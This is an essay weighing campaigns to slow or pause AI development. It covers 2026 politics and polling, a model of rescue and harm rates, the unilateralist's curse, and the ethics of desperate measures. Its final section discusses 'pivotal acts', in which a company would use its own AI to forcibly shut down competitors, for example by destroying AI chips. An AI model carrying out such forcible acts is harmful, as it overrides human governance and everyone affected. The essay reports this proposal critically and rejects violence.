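Support for slowing AI development has grown considerably since 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for it, and Elon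 Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

Some members of Congress have also pushed for a ban. On September 15 Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at a Washington conference on AI legislation called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Eight days later he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would also require developers to pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

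It is much harder to say how much of this is due to public campaigns. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that the company leaders spoke out after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. The employees who signed the July statement cited the companies' belief that they might be close to automating AI research. The researcher had predicted in 2023 that progress would increase the will to pause, and had favored persuasion inside the companies. Both progress and internal persuasion seem to have mattered here.

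Public opinion has several causes too, and people can want AI to slow down without a campaign about extinction. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Large majorities wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who wanted AI to slow down and whose main fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

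Some evidence supports the advocates' theory that activists create pressure and moderates use it. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and cites Sanders's proposal as the more extreme alternative. If that is why the companies acted, pressure worked much as advocates had hoped. But this is a journalist's reading of the companies' motives, and Berkowitz also mentions unpopular data centers and the approaching midterm elections.

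### Nuance and controversy

The public seems to hold more nuanced views than the researcher feared. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters described in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that developers shouldn't build AI until they can control it. That view is close to the principle behind a conditional pause.

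Polls are weaker evidence, however, because agreeing with a pollster is easy. The researcher pointed out that 32% of Americans say animals should have the same rights as people, although far fewer are vegetarian. The bills in Congress are better evidence, and they are mixed. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence regardless of test results, which fits the prediction. But its pause on other advanced systems would end once the government had safety rules, and later bills are much more detailed.

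Republicans and Democrats differ on some questions about AI but not others. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In Labow's figures from September 2026, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said that AI was developing too fast. These polls asked different questions, so they don't prove that the parties have moved apart.

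Opinions of AI companies, however, have split by party over time. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies about the same way in 2024, but that by May 2026 Republicans' views had become more positive and Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. During that period, a Republican administration that strongly supports AI development took office. People often follow their party's leaders, so the split could have happened without any campaign for a pause.

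In the survey of likely voters, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address loss of control of AI. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, found that two-thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties. These small gaps are fairly good evidence that advocacy about extreme risks hasn't caused the partisan split so far, because if warnings about extinction were dividing the parties, we would expect the widest gap on whether humans can keep control of AI.

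Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, which would matter a great deal for a global pause. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, about 60% of Democrats wanted the country to coordinate, and about 60% of Republicans wanted it to act independently.

### Working on appearances

Since September 2026 the companies have made promises that the public is likely to welcome. ABC News reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, including offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

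A company that cared only about looking safe could also have made these promises. OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 is somewhat better evidence that it cares about safety, because Altman gave safety work as the reason and the delay could be expensive. But companies postpone share offerings for many reasons.

The researcher predicted that pressure would push *useful* safety work aside, which is a narrower claim than Sacks's accusation. Testing it would require knowing how much computing power safety teams received before and after September 2026, how much of it went to work that the companies never announced, and whether managers rejected recommendations because they would be unpopular. None of the public statements provides that information, so this remains the least tested of the predicted harms, although the researcher gave it the most weight.

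Governments have passed and enforced little legislation so far, so it is also hard to judge whether they are focusing on appearances. The strongest bills require testing by independent experts and let officials block a release, which makes them far more substantial than a ban on plastic straws.

### Deadlock in Congress

Congress did stall. On September 15, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, an effort that *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents as an unusual moment of cooperation. House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). By the next day, legislation had almost no chance of passing before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold,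 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

Other causes explain what looks like the predicted deadlock better than too much public attention does. Congress had done little about advanced AI when the public paid less attention to it, and it seldom passes major laws just before an election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Ortutay and Sanders write that he resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, which is the national security argument that worried the researcher in 2023. Amodei accepted part of that argument, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead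 over Chinese companies.

Public attention has also coincided with government action. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have kept states from regulating AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, notes that the result matched what most Americans wanted, but doesn't claim to explain the senators' motives. In September 2026 California's governor ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

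By December the deadlock seemed to be easing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican co-sponsor. It would let officials limit how fast a company's systems improve and require human oversight of automated research. The White House had also given the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, the administration was already, in effect, requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models.

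None of the three bills has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Still, the government has gone much further than it had in 2023, and did so while the public was paying far more attention. That is evidence against the idea that public attention prevents action, though it doesn't prove that attention caused the government to act.

The researcher expected that ambitious measures would be achievable by about 2028 without a public campaign. Nobody can now settle whether that was right, because public pressure arrived anyway. One of the 2023 advocates seems to have been right that AI would become a political issue whatever the AI safety community did, a prediction the researcher had called a bare assertion.

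For a campaign that starts now, p(doom) already includes the existing controversy and will to act. The new campaign didn't cause either, so r and h are both probably lower than for a campaign in 2023. Their ratio could have moved either way. A little extra pressure could matter a lot if one of the bills is a few votes short, but pressure on members of Congress may achieve very little if the main obstacle is a president who fears losing to China.

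### What a supporter and an opponent have to believe

We can estimate r as the chance that a campaign wins an effective pause that wouldn't otherwise happen, times the share of doomed worlds that such a pause would save. We can estimate h as the chance that the campaign distorts safety work, times the share of surviving worlds that the distortion would ruin. The two sets of figures below are invented, but thoughtful people could hold either.

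| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a pause that wouldn't otherwise happen | 10% | 3% |
| Share of doomed worlds the pause would save | 20% | 20% |
| Rescue rate, r | 2% | 0.6% |
| Chance of distorting safety work | 20% | 60% |
| Share of surviving worlds the distortion would ruin | 10% | 25% |
| Harm rate, h | 2% | 15% |
| h/r | 1 | 25 |
| Break-even p(doom) | 50% | 96.2% |

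At the commenter's betting estimate of 77%, the campaign raises the probability of survival by 1.1 percentage points on the supporter's figures and lowers it by 3.0 points on the opponent's. At 89%, the campaign raises the probability by 1.6 points on the supporter's figures and lowers it by 1.1 points on the opponent's.

Most of the disagreement comes from the harm rate. If the supporter adopted the opponent's rescue rate, the break-even p(doom) would rise from 50% to 76.9%. Adopting the opponent's harm rate instead would raise it to 88.2%. The events of 2025 and 2026 provide more evidence about the chance of winning a pause than about damage to safety work inside companies, so they leave the larger part of the dispute unresolved.

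More generally, a supporter is right if h/r is below the odds of doom and wrong if it is above them. Those odds are 3.3 at a p(doom) of 77% and 8.1 at 89%. At 20% they are only 0.25, so the campaign would have to be more than four times as likely to save a doomed world as to ruin a surviving one.

In the threshold model, the supporter is right if the campaign lowers the average of Q by fewer standard deviations than this table shows.

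| p(doom) without the campaign | Spread multiplied by 1.1 | By 1.25 | By 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 89% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The first column is probably the most realistic, since even a very consequential campaign would widen the spread by only about a tenth. To justify the campaign in that case, a supporter with a p(doom) of 89% has to believe that its combined harms, minus the benefit of more will to act, lower the average by no more than about an eighth of a standard deviation. For an opponent with a p(doom) of 20%, a wider spread is itself harmful. If the campaign multiplied the spread by 1.25, it would have to raise the average by more than 0.21 standard deviations to be worthwhile, so the opponent could be right to oppose it even while agreeing that it would improve the safety effort on average.

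## Acting when others disagree

The supporter and the opponent may study each other's figures and still disagree. The 2023 researcher had this situation in mind when calling desperate measures uncooperative. Someone who thinks all work on AI safety is doomed may feel free to damage it, but the people doing that work think it could succeed. The researcher didn't know how this reasoning had become acceptable and wanted it to stop.

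A pessimist who argues that ruining the work does no harm if it was going to fail is assuming their own p(doom) is right, which is what the two sides disagree about. An optimist who is sure that AI is safe, and that delaying it causes deaths by holding up new medicines, could use the same reasoning to justify discrediting everyone who warns about extinction.

### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of several people can start a project that affects them all, and each acts alone whenever they feel sure enough, too many harmful projects go ahead, even when everybody means well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. It took only one of them, Thomas Austin, to think it was a good idea, and the rabbits he imported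 multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good. Each person estimates this value with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly goes ahead if their error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. If N people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

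1 − Φ(1)^N = 1 − 0.841^N.

The chance that at least one person goes ahead with the project is 29% with two people, 58% with five and 82% with ten. None of them is biased, but the person who most overestimates the project's value decides for everyone. The optimizer's curse has the same cause, except that the selection is among plans rather than people.

The formula assumes that people's errors are independent. If all five took their estimate from the same essay, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would still be 15.9%.

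The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block a good project, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. A campaign that damages other people's safety work raises both problems, because it starts one project and hinders another.

### How differences in p(doom) bring on the curse

The curse can apply even when people disagree only about p(doom). Suppose everyone accepts that the campaign in the running example has a rescue rate of 1% and a harm rate of 10%, so it breaks even at a p(doom) of 90.9%. Suppose also that the best estimate of p(doom), given all the evidence anyone has, is 80%. The campaign would then lower the probability of survival by 1.2 percentage points.

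Different groups' estimates will vary around 80%. If they have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, about two-thirds fall between 60% and 92%, and 18% are high enough to make the campaign look worthwhile. The chance that at least one group starts the campaign is then 63% with five independent groups and 98% with 20. Even if the best estimate were only 50%, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of the 20 starts it.

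A group whose p(doom) is just above the break-even point should ask why nobody else has acted. If others had the same opportunity and turned it down, their decisions are evidence that the group has made a mistake.

AI companies face the curse too. If several of them could build superhuman AI, the one with the lowest p(doom) may decide when it gets built. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions usually keep the curse under control. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects can pass it on for testing, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and thinks future AI fits all three categories.

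A pessimist can fairly say that the most confident company is also forcing its judgment on everyone else. But a second group acting alone doesn't undo the harm done by the first, so the comparison supports a rule that binds both groups.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. The simplest method is to share information and reasoning before deciding. If that is impossible or doesn't produce agreement, each person can ask what the project is probably worth if theirs is the highest estimate. Suppose projects are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If two people can't communicate, each should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

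People can also keep their opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would turn out. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help, because the most mistaken person would no longer decide every time. The table applies several of these methods to five people with independent errors.

| Method | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
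|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 57.8% | above 99.9% |
| The tallest person decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Each acts only if their estimate is above 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All five pool their information | 1.3% | 98.7% |

A vote does almost as well as pooling all the information, because a single extreme estimate can't decide the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the voters should be only those who could carry out the project or everyone it would affect, which for AI means everybody.

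By the second standard, public advocacy is less unilateral than it first appears, because campaigners can't impose a ban themselves. They have to persuade a large part of the public or its representatives. But a campaign could do harm even if it wins no legislation.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, also recommends building institutions that make such situations rarer. A law on who may develop superhuman AI, and under what conditions, would make them rarer among AI companies.

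### Dissenters who were right

Many people in history were right to act alone. One was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss his case, suggest that successes like this may be easier to remember than failures, and that a vote that included the public might have supported the leak. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done good overall by offsetting an excessive fear of defying authority.

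The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, adding examples such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so anyone who opposes a project should point to specific harms rather than a general rule against acting alone.

That is good advice, but the examples only weakly support desperate measures. Semmelweis could compare death rates before and after doctors began washing their hands, and a mistake would have affected only the patients of a few hospitals. A pessimist who gambles with everyone's survival can't make such a comparison or limit the damage.

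One commenter on the post warned that a majority may only be repeating one teacher's opinion. A group's opinion is useful evidence only if its members think for themselves, so the commenter recommended that people form their own views but coordinate with others before acting.

### An agreement between two camps

The 2023 commenter agreed that acting alone is bad, but doubted that "acting alone" is the right term when two large camps disagree and neither is small enough to be a lone defector. They suggested that the camps agree on predictions that would show which understands the situation better. Each camp would commit in advance to a specific action if one of its central assumptions proved wrong. They added that this would work only with enough time.

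Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* describes a continuing dispute within the AI safety movement between people who want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race to superintelligence and people who want to pause or ban AI research. A reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, quotes his view that the camps can coexist and pursue both strategies. The strategies can still conflict, since a pause could eliminate a careful company's lead, and helping that company could speed up the race.

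An agreement like the one the commenter suggested can be better for both camps. The intervention described earlier raises the probability of survival from 2% to 8% if making AI safe is hard, and lowers it from 90% to 80% if it is manageable. A pessimist who is 90% sure that the problem is hard expects acting now to add 4.4 percentage points to the probability of survival, while an optimist who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is hard expects acting now to subtract 6.8.

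Suppose the camps agree on a test, such as whether the methods that control current systems still work on much stronger ones. The methods fail 90% of the time if the problem is hard and 10% of the time if it is manageable. Both camps promise to support the intervention if the methods fail and to drop it if they work. The pessimist then expects a gain of

0.9 × 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.76 points,

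and the optimist expects a gain of

0.2 × 0.9 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.28 points.

The pessimist prefers this agreement to acting now, and the optimist prefers it to never acting. With a less reliable test, where the chances of failure are 80% and 20%, the figures are 4.12 for the pessimist and −0.64 for the optimist. The pessimist would then rather act now and the optimist would rather never act, though the optimist would still much prefer the agreement to acting now.

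If waiting for the result carries more than about an 8% chance that the intervention will come too late, the pessimist does better by acting now. This threshold assumes the optimists wouldn't oppose the intervention. If their opposition halved the benefit in the hard case, acting now would gain only 1.7 points, and the pessimist should wait unless the chance of being too late is above 64%.

Choosing the test may be harder. The commenter expected AI's abilities to grow very fast near the end, and someone who believes this may also expect safety methods to keep working until shortly before disaster. The two camps would then predict the same results until it was too late. An agreement made in September 2023 would have run for three years by September 2026, long enough for some tests. But the predictions from that debate that are easiest to check are about politics, such as whether AI would become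 a public issue, and they are weak evidence about how hard it is to make AI safe.

Nobody can commit a whole camp to the agreement, either. Even if most pessimists kept it, the most pessimistic group among them could still break it, and the unilateralist's curse would then recur within the camp.

### Gambling for resurrection

Leaders who are about to lose power face a similar temptation. George Downs and David Rocke wrote in 1994 about "gambling for resurrection", in which such a leader starts or prolongs a war because victory might save their position. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of staying in office at peace, and a 25% chance of winning a war and so staying in office. The leader gains from the war even though the country will probably lose it. *Peace through Insecurity*, by Chiozza and Goemans, explains that a leader who expects to be out of office soon has little time in power left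 to lose, so defeat adds little to the punishment.

Unlike doomed leaders who go to war, AI pessimists aren't protecting a private position and would die with everyone else. But they would still be gambling with a chance of survival that other people think is good. A pessimist who puts that chance at 5% sees little to lose, while an optimist who puts it at 80% sees the same action much as citizens see a doomed leader's war.

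Chiozza and Goemans tested whether leaders behave this way, using data on 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992. Because international crises and a leader's hold on power can each affect the other, they estimated both effects together. Victory did make leaders less likely to lose office, as the theory requires. But leaders at low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis as those at high risk. One explanation is that secure leaders can stay in office after a defeat.

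This is good evidence that insecurity doesn't usually make leaders aggressive, but weaker evidence about the most desperate leaders. The statistical model fits a steady trend, which could hide a few who gamble when removal is almost certain. The study also examined who starts crises, not who prolongs wars, and leaders already at war may have fewer alternatives.

### Why extreme pessimists reject violence

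Some of the people who think an AI catastrophe is most likely firmly oppose violence and other serious wrongdoing as a way to prevent it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish says that long odds don't justify carrying out bad plans.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay took a similar position, and some readers challenged it. One argued that people should break ethical rules if doing so would add even a one-in-100,000 chance of survival. Another replied that, as Yudkowsky had argued, people usually misjudge such tiny improvements and often mistake a loss for a gain. When somebody proposed reckless schemes while admitting the odds were low, the answer was that they would do something bad and almost certainly die anyway. They would also hurt the reputations of people gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity.

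Such acts have a rescue rate close to zero. Killing the head of an AI company would leave its researchers, computers and competitors in place. The harm could be large, because people who warn about AI would lose the trust of the public, governments and company employees. Most pessimists think survival depends on cooperation among these groups, so violence would damage their best hope. No p(doom) makes up for a rescue rate of zero, and the moral case against murder doesn't depend on this calculation.

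Desperation also makes people worse judges of their own plans. Alexander considers a forecaster who can correctly foresee that a particular assassination would turn out well. Far more people believe they have this ability than do, so the forecaster should suspect self-deception. Even a forecaster who is right should refuse to act, because a rule against killing is stable only if everyone follows it, including people who feel certain their case is an exception.

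Another argument against allowing exceptions is that both sides can claim them. Someone might say that building unsafe AI is a form of violence and justifies violence in return. One forum commenter pointed out that an optimist could say the same about delaying AI, since it might have saved some of the people who die every day. Neither claim rests on beliefs that everyone shares. If both sides acted on these claims, they would probably retaliate against each other and end the discussions that might change anyone's mind.

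None of this rules out government enforcement. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* observes that even taxes rest on the threat of force, but distinguishes lawful force from other violence. A ban on dangerous AI would rely on lawful force, as other laws do. One objection is that this distinction doesn't always match the one between states and everyone else. In the English Civil War, Parliament drew its legitimacy from rules that the king was breaking. That example may complicate the theory, but it doesn't justify attacking an AI company while legislators are still debating what to do.

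These arguments became more urgent in 2026. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in April. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. San Francisco police also responded to several threats against OpenAI and Anthropic employees.

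Fear of extinction may not explain all of this. One of the people who allegedly threatened Anthropic's staff had applied for a job there under a false name and accused the company of theft. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. If so, companies that promise to transform everyone's life whether people want it or not may contribute to the problem, along with those who say that everyone will die.

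People who write about extreme pessimism still have to consider how a few readers will react. One commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* noted that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If one dangerous plan does as much harm as 100 useful ones do good, an essay has to inspire more than 100 useful plans for each dangerous one. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but added that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. That limits the direct harm, but even a failed attack can discredit a movement.

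### Pivotal acts

Some pessimists have hoped that a careful AI company would use its own system to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one, which they call a pivotal act. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the version in which the first company to build safe, highly capable AI forcibly shuts down all its competitors. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported it, and others whose half-jokes about it, he thought, could frighten people as the technology became real.

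Supporters start from two claims that Critch largely accepts: advanced AI could cause human extinction, and even if the first group to build it does so safely, another group will probably build an unsafe version unless something stops it. Supporters conclude that the first group must stop the others itself. Critch replied that it could instead show neutral, influential outsiders what its systems can do and help them regulate the technology. He agreed that humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but didn't want AI companies to plan the shutdown.

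The intention could also do harm long before anyone acted on it. Other institutions wouldn't trust such a company, and its own staff might distrust one another. Once the company had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it before somebody intervened. Competitors who heard of the plan would fear an attack and cut corners to get ahead. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of building safe AI first, and the act would then save 20% of the doomed worlds, so the plan would save 2% of them overall. If the extra racing dooms 5% of the worlds that would otherwise survive, p* is 71%, even if the act itself never goes wrong.

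Critch later proposed that many institutions and countries work together to achieve the same result gradually. They might make the internet much more secure and set up a shared system for shutting down equipment that runs rogue AI. Yudkowsky thought this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor the world's computers, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He said he had deliberately used a blunt example, destroying all the specialized chips that AI runs on, to be frank about how alarming such acts are.

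Another defender of pivotal acts argued that a company can avoid causing harm and still fail to prevent it, as US regulators did when they restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. If careful companies are already slower than reckless ones, extra procedures could use up the time the careful ones need to make their systems safe. This defender welcomed Critch's gradual approach but didn't want pivotal acts to become taboo, because humanity would then be unprepared if one proved necessary. But Critch worried about the intentions of the very people who would have to prepare, so open discussion among researchers is easier to defend than a company's private plans.

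A third participant thought part of the disagreement came from differences in p(doom), since people who expect doom are more willing to support acts that widen the range of outcomes. The defender rejected that description and compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, rather than a desperate gamble. If that is right, the case for a pivotal act depends on a high rescue rate, not a wider range of outcomes, and its supporters have to show that the specific act would work. The third participant put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at only about 2–5%.
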